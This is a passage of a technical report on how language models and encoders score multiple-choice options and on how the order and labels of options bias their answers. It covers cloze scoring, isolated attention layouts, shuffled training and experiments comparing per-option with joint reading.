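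### The probability of the option's text

Cloze scoring, the simplest variant, scores each option by its log-probability given the question, $s_k = \ln P(o_k \mid q)$. The score depends only on the question and that option, so reordering the options does not change it.

This method goes wrong when the option part of the score is large. Each extra token lowers the score, and so does unusual wording. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but a language model spreads its probability over every possible answer, including "bathtub", which isn't on the list, so little remains for "whirlpool bath". The paper also reports that GPT-3, asked for the most populous nation in North America, scored "USA" above "Canada" but "Canada" above "U.S. of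 A.".

Their remedy is to subtract an estimate of the option part. The evaluator computes the log-probability of the same text after a generic prompt that contains no question, such as "the answer is:", and uses the difference:

$$s_k = \ln P(o_k \mid q) - \ln P(o_k \mid \text{generic prompt})$$

The table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, in percent. The second column gives its accuracy with only the generic prompt, which does not include the question.

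| Dataset | Guessing | Option text alone | Raw log-probability | Divided by length | Generic prompt subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 25 | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 50 | 56.0 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 25 | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuations) | 25 | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

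On OpenBookQA, scoring the option text alone does much worse than guessing, so the wording favored wrong answers, and subtracting the text-only score added 25 points. On HellaSwag, the text alone does much better than guessing, and subtracting its score cut accuracy by 4 points. Holtzman and colleagues found that many of HellaSwag's wrong endings, which an older model wrote, are strange even out of context, so their wording is evidence that they are wrong. COPA fits this pattern less well. Still, the option part of the score is clearly not always noise, and a correction that removes it can discard useful evidence.

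Dividing by length may work for a similar reason. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the number of tokens in a text is a rough estimate of how improbable the text is without the question.

GPT-3 is now very old, and cloze scoring is less useful for stronger models. Sood and Savelka compared it with letter prediction on five benchmarks, without fine-tuning the models. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 averaged 51.8% with cloze scoring, based on the log-probability of each option's text, and 40.7% with letter prediction. The 8-billion-parameter model did better with letters, averaging 82.6% compared with 68.5% for cloze scoring. Part of that advantage may come from having all the options in the prompt, since cloze scoring leaves out the rival options.

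### A trained head

A head like $w$ learns its own measure of a good answer, so it need not penalise long or unusual texts. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues used this design for OpenAI's first GPT model, described in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018). They joined the passage, the question and one possible answer with a separator token, ran the model on each sequence independently, and applied a softmax across the linear layer's outputs for all the answers. On RACE, a set of reading questions from English exams in Chinese schools, the model scored 59.0%, compared with 53.3% for the best earlier system. During fine-tuning they also kept training the model to predict the text, at half weight, to help it generalise.

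*BERT*, published later the same year, used the design described earlier. It computed each score from the first token instead of the last, which works because BERT's attention runs in both directions. It beat GPT on SWAG by 8.3 points.

These models are far behind current ones, but the design has changed very little. Sood and Savelka's head does the same calculation as GPT's, and in their tests it beat letter prediction on the smallest models. But $w$ starts out untrained, so the system can't answer questions until a developer has fine-tuned it.

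### A true-or-false judgement for each option

The softmax loss depends only on how the right option scores relative to the others on its list. *What do we expect from Multiple-choice QA Systems?* (2020) argued that a model trained this way needs only a minimal distinction between the right option and the wrong ones, so what it learns depends on how hard the wrong ones are. The alternative is to judge each option true or false separately.

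Ghosal, Majumder and colleagues (2022), in *Two is Better than Many?*, compared the two approaches on RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two encoders in the BERT family. Treat each score as the log-odds that the option is true, so that its probability of being true is $t_k = 1/(1+e^{-s_k})$. The loss is

$$L = -\ln t_c - \sum_{k \neq c} \ln(1 - t_k)$$

and its slope is $t_k - 1$ for the correct option and $t_k$ for the others. With scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, the four values of $t$ are 0.88, 0.73, 0.62 and 0.50. The slopes are −0.12, 0.73, 0.62 and 0.50, whereas the softmax gave −0.42, 0.21, 0.13 and 0.08. Carbon dioxide is already ahead, but the true-or-false loss still pushes hard on oxygen, because calling it true with probability 0.73 is an error in its own right. The question part of the score no longer cancels during training. It does still cancel when the program picks the highest score.

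True-or-false training did better on most of the datasets. On one that asks which of two events best explains a story, DeBERTa scored 92.2% with true-or-false training and 89.8% with softmax training. On PIQA, a test of practical physical knowledge, softmax training scored higher, 87.8% to 86.1%. PIQA's options are often nearly identical. In one question, both options describe pressing a water bottle against an egg yolk, but only one includes squeezing the bottle first and then releasing it.

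Ghosal and colleagues suspect that a softmax better captures small differences between options. The softmax did better on both datasets with very similar options, but it also did better on Social IQA, whose options are not especially similar, so similarity can't be the whole explanation. The separate judgements were also often inconsistent. DeBERTa classified both options as true on 25.6% of PIQA questions, and all eight as false on 37.4% of the questions in QASC, a science dataset.

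Later evidence, however, favors softmax training even for judging a single answer with no rivals, a task where true-or-false training should have the advantage. *LLM Distillation for Efficient Few-Shot Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2024) trained small models on questions written by a Llama model. Models trained with a softmax and then given one fixed threshold for "true" outperformed those trained directly on true-or-false labels from the same generated data. This suggests that the part of the score that depends only on the question didn't drift much. Softmax training leaves that part free to drift, which in theory should prevent a fixed threshold from carrying over between questions.

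Separate judgements can be turned into one set of probabilities if exactly one option is correct. Teng and colleagues treat the judgements as independent and compute the chance that option $k$ is true and all the others are false:

$$\frac{t_k \prod_{j\neq k}(1-t_j)}{\sum_i t_i \prod_{j\neq i}(1-t_j)} = \frac{t_k/(1-t_k)}{\sum_i t_i/(1-t_i)} = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

The middle step divides the numerator and denominator by the product of all the $(1-t_j)$, and the last step uses $t/(1-t) = e^{s}$. The result is the ordinary softmax, which gives carbon dioxide a probability of 0.58. Rescaling the four values of $t$ to sum to one, as in the earlier example with Jev's Noul questions, gives 0.32, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.18. The ranking is the same, but the probabilities are much flatter, which matters when a program acts on them.

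### Separate vectors for question and option

In the variants above, the model reads the question and the option together. It is cheaper to turn each into a vector separately and compare the vectors. If $u$ is the question's vector and $v_k$ the option's, the score is

$$s_k = c \cdot \cos(u, v_k)$$

where $c$ is a learned scale and the cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way. A system can compute an option's vector once and reuse it for every question.

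Mantha (2026), in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested this approach on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Mantha kept the language models frozen and trained only two small networks, which turn the models' outputs into vectors of 512 numbers. The best system, built on Qwen3-8B, answered 46.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 25.0% for guessing. Med-PaLM 2, a large medical model from 2023, has a reported score of 72.3% under a different protocol.

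This design loses detail in the match part of the score. The model can't compare individual words in the question with individual words in the option, because it has already compressed the question and the option into 512 numbers each. A question asking which option is *not* true is especially hard for a method that rewards similarity. The Qwen3-8B system correctly answered 34.9% of the questions with words such as "not" or "except", and 48.7% of the rest.

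An option part can survive here as well. If $\bar{u}$ is the average question vector, then

$$u \cdot v_k = \bar{u}\cdot v_k + (u - \bar{u})\cdot v_k$$

and the first term depends on the option alone. The dataset offers something for it to learn: always picking the option that was most often correct in training scores 28.1%. To check, Mantha paired each question with another question's options. That leaves the option part in place and destroys the match. Accuracy fell to chance, so the system was getting little or nothing from the options by themselves.

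### How position gets back in

The proof assumes that the input for each option contains the question, the option's text and nothing that depends on the list. An input such as "C. carbon dioxide" breaks this assumption because it includes the label, so any bias toward C becomes part of that option's score. Reordering the list changes the label and therefore the score, even though the model scores each option separately.

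Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, show how strongly an option's name in the input can affect the answer. They studied open decision models in which each option has a short name, such as "billing", and a written definition. Three models from the LAYA family received the name followed by the definition, while a fourth model, VON, received only the definition. When the researchers removed the names from the LAYA models' input, without changing any parameters, the answers no longer depended on the names. When they added names to VON's input and gave an option a name that contradicted its definition, accuracy fell from 85.1% to 22.8%.

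The size of the effect may not carry over, because these models read all their options in one sequence and the names, unlike letters, had meanings, but the mechanism does carry over. Azizi and colleagues suggest testing any system by asking the same question twice, changing only the labels, and comparing the probabilities.

Ties are a less obvious way for answer position to affect accuracy. When two options have the same top score, common code returns whichever comes first. A broken model that gives every option a score of 0 would therefore get 100% accuracy on the GPQA Diamond source file, which always lists the correct answer first. Mantha's scoring splits the credit among the tied options, so the same model would get 25%.

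Exact ties are more common than you might expect because many models store numbers at low precision. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, numbers between 8 and 16 come in steps of 0.0625, so scores of 9.98 and 10.02 both round to 10. Rounding can also change which option wins a near-tie when someone adds another option, as Teng and colleagues note of their own system.

Information about position returns most fully when each option has its own input but that input still contains the whole list. Reward models often work this way on multiple-choice questions. In *One Bias After Another*, the user's message held a question and four lettered options, and the reward model scored four possible replies, such as "The answer is C. carbon dioxide." It scored each reply in a separate run, and the highest score counted as its choice. Every run therefore included all four options, even though the procedure looks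 like per-option scoring.

The researchers put the correct answer in each position in turn. The table gives the recall spread, in percentage points, of the five reward models they tested.

| Reward model | GSM8K (school maths) | MMLU | PlausibleQA (facts) | BIG-bench (mixed tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27.7 | 15.0 | 26.7 | 19.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 | 1.4 | 14.3 | 6.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 2.4 |
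| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 | 5.3 | 10.8 | 6.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 3.8 |

A second test ruled out the letter in each reply as the cause of the spread. The user's message gave the options in an ordinary sentence ("The answer is either …"), and the reply contained only the answer's text. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a public ranking of reward models at the time, still had a 24.3-point gap on the maths questions between correct answers listed first and those listed last, but it had no gap on BIG-bench. DeBERTa favoured the last option, and the other models tended to favour the first.

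The researchers then tried to remove the bias inside the models. They found directions in each model's final representation that tracked the position of the chosen answer, and subtracted them before computing the reward. On the lettered maths questions, this cut DeBERTa's spread from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's fell only from 17.2 to 16.0. Deleting the list from the user's message and the letter from the reply would reduce every spread in the table to zero, apart from ties, but the reward model would then have to judge each reply without seeing the alternatives.

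## Isolating the options within a single pass

Per-option scoring makes the model process the question again for every option. For a 400-token document with twelve options of five tokens each, the twelve inputs total 4,860 tokens, while a single input with the document and all the options has 460. An isolated layout keeps the single input but prevents the options from attending to one another. It changes the attention mask, which controls which tokens can attend to which, and the position numbers, which give the model each token's position.

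### The mask and the position numbers

In a left-to-right model, each token can normally attend to itself and every token before it. The isolated layout stops tokens in one option from attending to tokens in another. It also starts every option at the same position number, as if each one came straight after the question.

The table shows both changes for a three-option version of the gas question. The question has 12 tokens, and each word of an option is one token.

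| Token | Position in ordinary list | Can read (besides itself) | Position in isolated layout | Can read (besides itself) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oxygen | 13 | question | 13 | question |
| nitrogen | 14 | question, oxygen | 13 | question |
| carbon | 15 | question, oxygen, nitrogen | 13 | question |
| dioxide | 16 | question, oxygen, nitrogen, carbon | 14 | question, carbon |
| Answer: | 17 | everything before it | 15 | everything before it |

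If carbon dioxide moves to the top of the ordinary list, its position numbers change from 15 and 16 to 13 and 14, and "carbon" can no longer attend to the other two gases. In the isolated layout, its position numbers and the tokens it can attend to stay the same wherever it appears in the list.

This is enough to make order irrelevant, because attention is a weighted sum. In simplified form, the output for token $i$ is

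$$\sum_j M_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,W(x_j + p_j)$$

where $M_{ij}$ is 1 if token $i$ can read token $j$ and 0 otherwise, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $W$ is a learned matrix, $x_j$ is the content of token $j$ and $p_j$ encodes its position. A sum is the same whatever the order of its terms, so the order of the options can matter only through the mask and the position numbers. McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, prove that neither changes when the options move.

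With the mask alone, "carbon" would have position number 13 at the top of the list and 15 at the end. It would be further from the question at the end, and the model could learn to use that distance.

Even if the options share position numbers, a left-to-right model can still reveal their order, because tokens in later options can attend to earlier ones. *Set-LLM* tested this effect by removing all position numbers from Gemma 2B and fine-tuning it on CommonsenseQA with the ordinary left-to-right mask. The model averaged 68.5% accuracy over 24 orders of the options but answered only 57.3% of the questions correctly under all 24, so order still affected its answers.

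In models that let every token in the prompt attend to every other, shared numbers remove the order of the options, but they also remove information about which words belong together. Suppose one list says that Paris is great and London is awful, and another says the reverse. Both lists contain the same words with the same numbers, so the model can't distinguish them. Adding the mask fixes this, because "great" can then attend to the city in its own statement but not to the other city. In the same experiments with Gemma 2B, adding the mask to shared numbers raised accuracy from 51.3% to 57.8% on ARC-Challenge and from 81.2% to 84.3% on PIQA.

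### Independent of order, but not always of the other options

An isolated layout can give exactly the same scores as separate inputs. In the table, "carbon" and "dioxide" attend to the same tokens, with the same position numbers, as they would in a separate input. If the model computes the option's score from "dioxide", that score depends only on the question and that option, so the earlier proof for separate scoring applies. A score computed from "Answer:" depends on all three options, but not on their order.

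In an encoder, where attention runs in both directions, information can also pass between options through the question. If the question word "gas" attends to "nitrogen" in one layer and "carbon" attends to "gas" in the next, the nitrogen option can affect the score for carbon dioxide. The mask can prevent this by also blocking attention from the question to the options. Without that extra block, the scores are still independent of option order, but the system does not meet this report's definition of per-option scoring.

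*Zero-Shot Learners for Natural Language Understanding via a Unified Multiple Choice Perspective* (2022) describes UniMC, an early encoder of this kind with 235 million parameters. UniMC puts a marker before each option, predicts "yes" or "no" at each marker, and applies a softmax to the "yes" scores. Its mask stops the options from attending to each other directly, but they can still influence one another through the passage that follows them.

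The researchers tested the two parts of the design separately on five kinds of task, where guessing would average 38.4%. Accuracy was 39.1% with only the new position numbers and tags separating the options from the passage, 78.0% with only the mask, and 78.6% with both. The mask accounted for almost all of the improvement, but the Laya model's results below show that an encoder doesn't generally need one to do better than guessing. The five-task figures measure accuracy, not sensitivity to order, so they don't show that the mask alone removes a position shortcut.

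### Using the layout without training

Set-Based Prompting, a method by McIlroy-Young and colleagues, applies the isolated layout to a trained model without changing its parameters. They tested it on GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with up to 13 billion parameters. They put each option in quotation marks instead of labeling it with a letter, because letters would have revealed the order of the options. They took the option text with the highest probability as the answer.

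Order no longer had any effect, but accuracy sometimes fell. On CommonsenseQA, every model except Llama 3 8B Instruct scored no lower than the share of questions it normally got right in both the original and the reversed order, and no higher than the share it normally got right in at least one of them. That range is wide. With five options, a model that guessed independently each time would be right in both orders on 4% of questions and in at least one on 36%.

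Their test with all 24 orders of MMLU's options is more informative. With the isolated layout, Llama 2 models scored within or above the middle half of the 24 accuracies they got with the ordinary layout. Llama 3 models scored only about as well as they did with the ordinary layout in their worst order.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest three reasons for the drop in accuracy. The model does less computation, it can't use one option to interpret another, and it receives an input unlike any in its training. One result supports the last explanation. On MMLU, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 model outscored its base model with the ordinary layout, but the two were almost equal with the isolated one, perhaps because instruction tuning hadn't prepared the model for the new layout. Putting numbers back in front of the options raised accuracy but removed the guarantee that their order wouldn't affect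 the answer.

They also tested each half of the method separately on 20 MMLU subjects. Changing the mask reduced the difference between the original and reversed orders much more than changing the position numbers did, though the size of the effect varied between models.

### Training a model on the isolated layout

If unfamiliarity causes the loss, training on the layout should reverse it. In *Order Independence With Finetuning*, Brown and McIlroy (2025) fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on about 12,000 MMLU questions in the isolated layout, then tested them on other datasets. On CommonsenseQA, both fine-tuned models scored higher with the isolated layout than the original models did with the ordinary one, even when the original models were credited with the better result from two option orders on each question.

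This worked with only one of the two losses they tried. Let $p$ be the average log-probability per token of the correct text, and $n$ that of the most probable wrong text. The successful loss was

$$\max(0,\ m-(p-n))$$

where $m$ is the lead that the correct option should have. With $m=0.5$, for example, a lead of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.3, and a lead of 0.5 or more gives no loss. Cross-entropy on the tokens of the correct text lowered accuracy, which Brown and McIlroy attribute to the lack of any direct penalty for giving a wrong text almost the same probability. This is not evidence against the softmax used in per-option scoring, which does lower the scores of wrong options.

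*Set-LLM* fine-tuned five newer models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets. Models with the isolated layout had higher average accuracy than those with the ordinary layout in 18 of 20 comparisons, and beat a majority vote over many orders in 16. On CommonsenseQA, Llama 3.1 8B scored 85.3% with the isolated layout. The ordinary version averaged 84.0%, but got only 77.9% of the questions right in every one of the 24 orders tested. The models could still use all the options when answering, so these results don't show how accurate strictly separate scoring would be.

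The guarantee also requires enough numerical precision. Reordering the options changes the order in which a computer adds numbers, and because each addition is rounded, the results can differ slightly. *Set-LLM* used 16-bit numbers for training but 32-bit numbers for testing, and found no inconsistencies in its tests.

### One model trained with three arrangements

*Maya a1*, a study published in November 2026, makes the most direct comparison of shuffling and isolation. It examined Laya, an open decision model with 421 million parameters. Laya scores its options jointly. In its input, a marker precedes each option, and the text to be judged comes after the list. Two layers added after the encoder also let the markers' representations influence one another.

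Those added layers contain no information about position, so order can affect the scores only through the encoder. Laya's developers noted in a code comment that the raw scores of five identical options differed by as much as 3.59. Their code also includes an isolated layout, called "parallel", but all the published models use the ordinary one.

*Maya a1* tested Laya on 951 questions with three, five or twelve options, such as which department should handle a customer's message or what kind of fault a hardware report describes. It presented the options in every rotation for questions with three or five options, and in six random orders for those with twelve. It then fine-tuned three copies of Laya on the same 2,818 questions. One was trained with the options in a fixed order, one with a new random order in every epoch, and one with both shuffling and the isolated layout.

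| Model | Flip rate, all questions | Flip rate, 605 English questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 25.8% | 19.7% | 69.1% |
| Fine-tuned, fixed order | 11.4% | 8.3% | 86.6% |
| Fine-tuned, shuffled | 7.2% | 4.5% | 86.3% |
| Fine-tuned, isolated and shuffled | 0.5% | 0.3% | 86.0% |

Fine-tuning without shuffling accounted for 14.4 points of the 18.6-point fall in the flip rate. It also made the model much more accurate, which left fewer questions where the model was unsure and position could affect its answer. The released model changed its answer on 54% of questions in the third where it was least confident, and on 8% in the third where it was most confident. Shuffling lowered the flip rate by another 4.2 points, and isolation removed nearly all the remaining flips without a clear loss of accuracy.

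On 28 questions in Tamil, the released model flipped its answer on 89%, and the model trained on shuffled options did so on 11%. Accuracy rose only from 36% to 39%, against 33% for guessing. Shuffled training made the model's answers more consistent but did not teach it to read Tamil.

The isolated model's remaining 0.5% is about five questions. Option order should have no effect in this design, so the likely cause is rounding on near-ties, although *Maya a1* did not test this.

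A confidence-weighted vote over all the orders raised the released model's accuracy only from 69.1% to 69.7%, because most of its errors were the same in every order.

### Twelve identical options

*Maya a1* also ran the identical-options test described earlier. The options had the same description but different letters as names, which the study assigned to positions at random. With twelve options, an even share is 8.3%, but the shares the released model gave to each position ranged from 4% to about 18%.

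The table compares this preference with results on 270 ordinary questions about the topic of a support ticket, each asked in 24 random orders. The accuracy gap here is corrected for differences in question difficulty.

| Model | Flip rate, ordinary questions | Accuracy gap, ordinary questions | Most to least favoured position, identical options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 35.2% | 10.1 points | 4.9 to 1 |
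| Fine-tuned, fixed order | 13.0% | 4.5 points | 1.4 to 1 |
| Fine-tuned, shuffled | 10.7% | 1.4 points | 2.2 to 1 |
| Fine-tuned, isolated and shuffled | 0.0% | 0.0 points | 1.2 to 1 |

The shuffled model clearly preferred some positions when the options were identical, yet its accuracy gap of 1.4 points was no larger than chance would produce. Its preference may be too weak to change most answers. A preference of 2.2 to 1 can overturn only a lead of less than about 0.8 in score, and most leads were probably larger after fine-tuning. The shuffled model reached the released model's highest confidence band on 761 of the 951 questions, and its answer flipped on only 0.7% of those.

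Training also put little pressure on the model to lose the position preference. Nearly all the training questions had a clear answer, because the model that wrote them had to reach the same answer on a second reading. A small position preference hardly changes the loss on questions that a model answers confidently. The model never had to divide its probability evenly among twelve identical texts during training.

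The fixed-order model had a weaker position preference than the shuffled one but flipped more often, possibly because it had learned to link particular positions with particular content. In the support-ticket question, "refund" was always sixth during fixed-order training, so the model could have learned that a message about a refund points to the sixth option. That link would cause errors when "refund" moved, but it would not make the model favour the sixth position when the message had nothing to do with the options. This explanation is an inference, and because the test used only one run of each model, the difference could also be due to chance.

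The isolated model's ratio of 1.2 to 1 could have arisen even if the model could not detect position. The options had different letters, and random assignment can put the letters the model is biased toward in some positions slightly more often than in others.

### Why names still matter

All the models gave some letters more probability than others in the identical-options test. With twelve options, making the average probability equal across letters would have required moving 6.2% of the total for the isolated model, 6.7% for the shuffled model and 12.5% for the released one.

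Neither isolation nor shuffling can remove this preference if each option keeps its name, because the name is part of the option's text and moves with it. Leaving the names out of the input, as Azizi and colleagues did, would remove the preference, provided the description contains everything the model needs. Assigning names at random during training would remove the reward for relying on them, but some preference could remain, as with position.

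### How far the Laya results reach

One language model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote and labelled both the training and test questions. *Maya a1* kept a question only if a second, blind reading by Qwen gave the same answer, which removed ambiguous questions but also some that were just hard. A model from another family, gemma4-31b, agreed with 94% to 99% of the labels in five test sets, but no person checked them. High accuracy may therefore partly reflect familiarity with Qwen's style. This matters less for the flip rate, which doesn't use the labels, but messier text written by people could contain more uncertain questions and produce more flips.

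The results also come from one encoder, ModernBERT-large, and the benefit of shuffling varied between training runs. Four runs with shuffling gave flip rates of 7.2%, 9.6%, 7.9% and 9.3%, averaging 8.5%. Three runs without it gave 11.4%, 13.8% and 8.6%, averaging 11.3%. The difference of 2.8 points has a standard error of about 1.6, which suggests that shuffling helps but doesn't establish it firmly. *Maya a1* trained the isolated model only once. The model's low flip rate follows from its design and should not depend on the run, but its accuracy could vary.

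In *Rigel-Ladon*, Khan, Tiwari and Kumar (2026) ran further tests on Laya. Khan is also the first author of *Maya a1*, and both studies use the same fine-tuned model, so this was not an independent replication. They tested the support-ticket question with its options in 24 orders and counted only the cases where a model was right in some orders and wrong in others. The rates were 31.5% for the released model, 13.0% with a fixed order, 10.7% with shuffling and 0.0% with isolation. The released model's rate is lower than the 35.2% in *Maya a1* because it leaves out switches from one wrong option to another. When the options were identical, the most favoured position received 2.17 times an even share in the released model, 1.19 times with a fixed order, 1.54 times with shuffling and 1.11 times with isolation.

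Khan and colleagues found that the isolated model's accuracy ranged from 88% to 95% depending on the position of the correct option, even though none of its answers changed when the options were reordered. They conclude that isolation does not equalise accuracy across positions, but when *Maya a1* corrected for question difficulty, the gap was zero. Random orders do not put every question's correct option in every position equally often, so some positions had easier questions than others.

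The most useful addition in *Rigel-Ladon* is a type of question that was not in the fine-tuning data, which asks which of twelve departments should handle a staff request. On the support-ticket question, which was in the data, 12% of the released model's answers differed between two random orders of the options, compared with 2% for the shuffled model. On the staff requests, 8% differed for both models. Shuffled training apparently made the model more stable on the type of question it was trained on, but not on the new one.

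Accuracy on the staff requests also fell from the first position to the last, by 6.4 points for the released model and 7.6 for the shuffled one. This evidence is weaker, because Khan and colleagues looked for a trend only after their planned test had found no clear position effect in five of six comparisons. They did not test the isolated model on staff requests. Its layout should keep its answers there from depending on order too, but its accuracy on a new type of question is unknown.

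## Experiments comparing separate and joint reading of options

The isolated version of Laya kept its accuracy, but its final layers still let the options influence one another's scores. To measure the effect of scoring each option separately, researchers have to train two versions of a model that differ only in how they read the options. Stekel came closest to this comparison in October 2026, using a small encoder from the Crivo family.

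### The Crivo experiment

Stekel trained several versions of a 32-million-parameter encoder on the same 150,000 questions, running each version three times with different random seeds. The joint version reads the instructions, the text to be judged and all the options in one sequence, while the per-option version reads the instructions and the text again for each option. Both use the same option markers and the same kind of head. Stekel shuffled the options during training, so the joint version already had the simplest remedy for a position shortcut.

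The main test was a sample of questions from 37 benchmarks. These have different numbers of options, so Stekel corrects each benchmark's score for guessing. If $s$ is the model's score and $c$ is the score that guessing would give, then

$$\text{skill} = \frac{s-c}{1-c}$$

Skill is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. On four-option questions, a skill of 0.245 corresponds to an accuracy of 43.4%.

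A fair comparison must also account for the amount of training. Each training step processes a fixed number of tokens, and the per-option version repeats the text for every option, so the same 150,000 questions take 6,858 steps in the per-option version but only 2,112 in the joint one. The extra steps alone could produce a better model.

Stekel added two controls, both of which give the joint version as many training steps as the per-option version. In the matched-steps control, the joint version makes one pass through the questions, with fewer questions per step. In the matched-compute control, it keeps the full number of questions per step and goes through the questions about 3.25 times. The matched-compute control is the main comparison. The numbers of tokens its two versions process differ by a factor of only 1.18, and Stekel recorded the plan for it before running it.

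The table shows averages over three runs. System1-Arena is a separate benchmark of 209 decision tasks. Stekel used at most 60 questions from each task.

| Version | Skill, 37 benchmarks | Accuracy, System1-Arena | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, one pass through the data | 0.180 | 40.6% | 27.7% |
| Joint, matched steps | 0.187 | 41.7% | 26.2% |
| Joint, matched compute | 0.217 | 42.4% | 25.3% |
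| Per-option | 0.245 | 45.5% | 0% |

At matched compute, per-option scoring leads by 0.028 (95% confidence interval 0.015 to 0.042), or about 2 points of accuracy on four-option questions. Matching only the number of steps would have given a lead of 0.058, about half of which came from extra computation.

The difference in flip rates is much larger and follows from the design, though flips can still occur in practice when options are scored separately. Stekel also tested an older DeBERTa classifier that scores each option in its own sequence, and 2% of its answers changed when the options were reordered. Stekel did not trace the cause.

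The confidence interval is based on only three runs of each version and assumes that results are normally distributed across runs. A permutation test avoids that assumption by measuring how often a random split of the six runs into two groups of three gives a difference at least as large as the observed one. There are only 20 such splits, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.10, even if every run of one version scores higher than every run of the other.

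The matched-compute control also has a weakness, because the joint version saw every question more than three times and repetition can make a model overfit. On two of the benchmarks with the largest gaps, the joint version did worse after repeated passes than after one, so part of the per-option version's lead may reflect harm from repetition. Stekel suggests a stricter control that gives the joint version about 3.25 times as many different questions instead of repeating the same ones.

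Per-option scoring's lead also varies across benchmarks. It did better on 22 and worse on 10, with a median gain of only 0.009. Most of the average gain comes from five benchmarks, with gains of 0.12 to 0.33. On ContractNLI, which asks whether a contract supports a statement, the joint version scored 0.127 higher.

### Little gain on unfamiliar tasks

Stekel checked which System1-Arena tasks had source data in the Crivo training set. On the 145 tasks without such data, per-option scoring led by 1.1 points at matched compute (interval −0.9 to 3.1). On four unfamiliar text classification datasets, it led by 2.5 points on a measure similar to accuracy (interval −3.4 to 8.4), though both intervals include zero.

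The lead over all 209 tasks was 3.1 points, so the lead on the 64 familiar tasks must have been about 7.6 points. Most of the advantage on this benchmark therefore came from tasks resembling the training data. A gain of 2 or 3 points on new tasks remains possible, but the results don't establish one.

The released Crivo model of the same size shows how much the training data matters. Stekel trained this model, which reads the options jointly, on about five times as many different questions. Its skill on the 37 benchmarks was 0.305, compared with 0.245 for the per-option version, because many of the extra questions came from the same sources as those benchmarks. On System1-Arena it scored 44.7%, compared with 45.5% for the per-option version. Stekel did not train a per-option model on the full dataset.

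### The advantage depends on the starting model

All the versions described so far started from a reranker, a model that search systems use to sort their results. A reranker reads a query and one document together and scores how well they match. Per-option scoring gives the model an input of the same form, with the question as the query and the option as the document. Joint reading gives it a list of several options, which it was not trained to read.

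To test whether this mattered, Stekel repeated the matched-compute comparison, starting from the encoder as it was before its training as a reranker. The table gives the skill on the 37 benchmarks.

| Starting model | Joint | Per-option | Per-option lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 0.226 | 0.214 | −0.011 |
| Reranker | 0.217 | 0.245 | +0.028 |

The two ways of reading performed indistinguishably when training started from the original encoder, and the interval for their difference was −0.038 to 0.015. Starting from the reranker raised the per-option version's skill by 0.031 and left the joint version's about the same. The same pattern appeared on System1-Arena. Stekel attributes it to the match between the reranker's earlier training and the per-option format, although the experiment does not test this directly.

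These results make it hard to argue that separate reading is more accurate in itself. A developer who starts from an ordinary encoder of this size can expect per-option scoring to make answers independent of option order, but they give no reason to expect higher accuracy.

### Position bias is too small to explain the lead

The per-option version can't learn a position shortcut, and the joint versions had only a small position bias. Their accuracy was 1.5 points lower when the correct option was first or last than when it was elsewhere. Removing that dip could raise their overall accuracy by at most 1.5 points, and by less if many correct answers are in the middle, so position bias can explain only that much of the per-option version's lead. The lead also didn't grow with the number of options or the length of the input.

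A flip rate of 25% can occur with a bias this small, as in the earlier worked example. The flips could still lower accuracy by adding errors that favour no position. Averaging the joint version's probabilities over several option orders would show how much accuracy it loses to these errors. Voting over orders gained only 0.6 points for Laya, a similar joint encoder, so the loss may be small here too.

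In the per-option version, unlike the joint one, the options can't influence one another, and the model rereads the text with each option in view. Stekel did not test a layout that isolates the options but reads the text only once, which would separate the effects of these two differences.

### The same comparison inside a frozen 8-billion-parameter model

Panchal (2026), in *FunDM*, ran a similar comparison on Qwen3-8B. Panchal left the language model unchanged and trained only small heads on its representations, using labelled science and medical questions. Panchal then tested them on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 difficult exam questions with up to ten options, which was not part of the training data.

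Each head received the options in three arrangements. In "option alone", the language model read the question and each option in separate sequences, so only the head could relate them. In "question with option", it read the question with one option at a time. In "full list", it read the question and all the options together. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs, in percent.

| Head | Option alone | Question with option | Full list |
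|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 16.0 | 34.2 | 31.7 |
| Dot product after a layer that mixes the options | 15.9 | 36.6 | 33.2 |
| Larger network with cosine scores | 16.3 | 36.9 | 32.7 |

Reading the question together with each option more than doubled accuracy compared with encoding the question and options separately. It also scored 2.5 to 4.2 points higher than reading all the options together. The 2.5-point lead is uncertain because both scores being compared varied by about 1.5 points between runs. The 4.2-point lead is clearer, and it comes from a head that scores each option independently. The head with the mixing layer lets options affect one another's scores even when the language model has read them separately.

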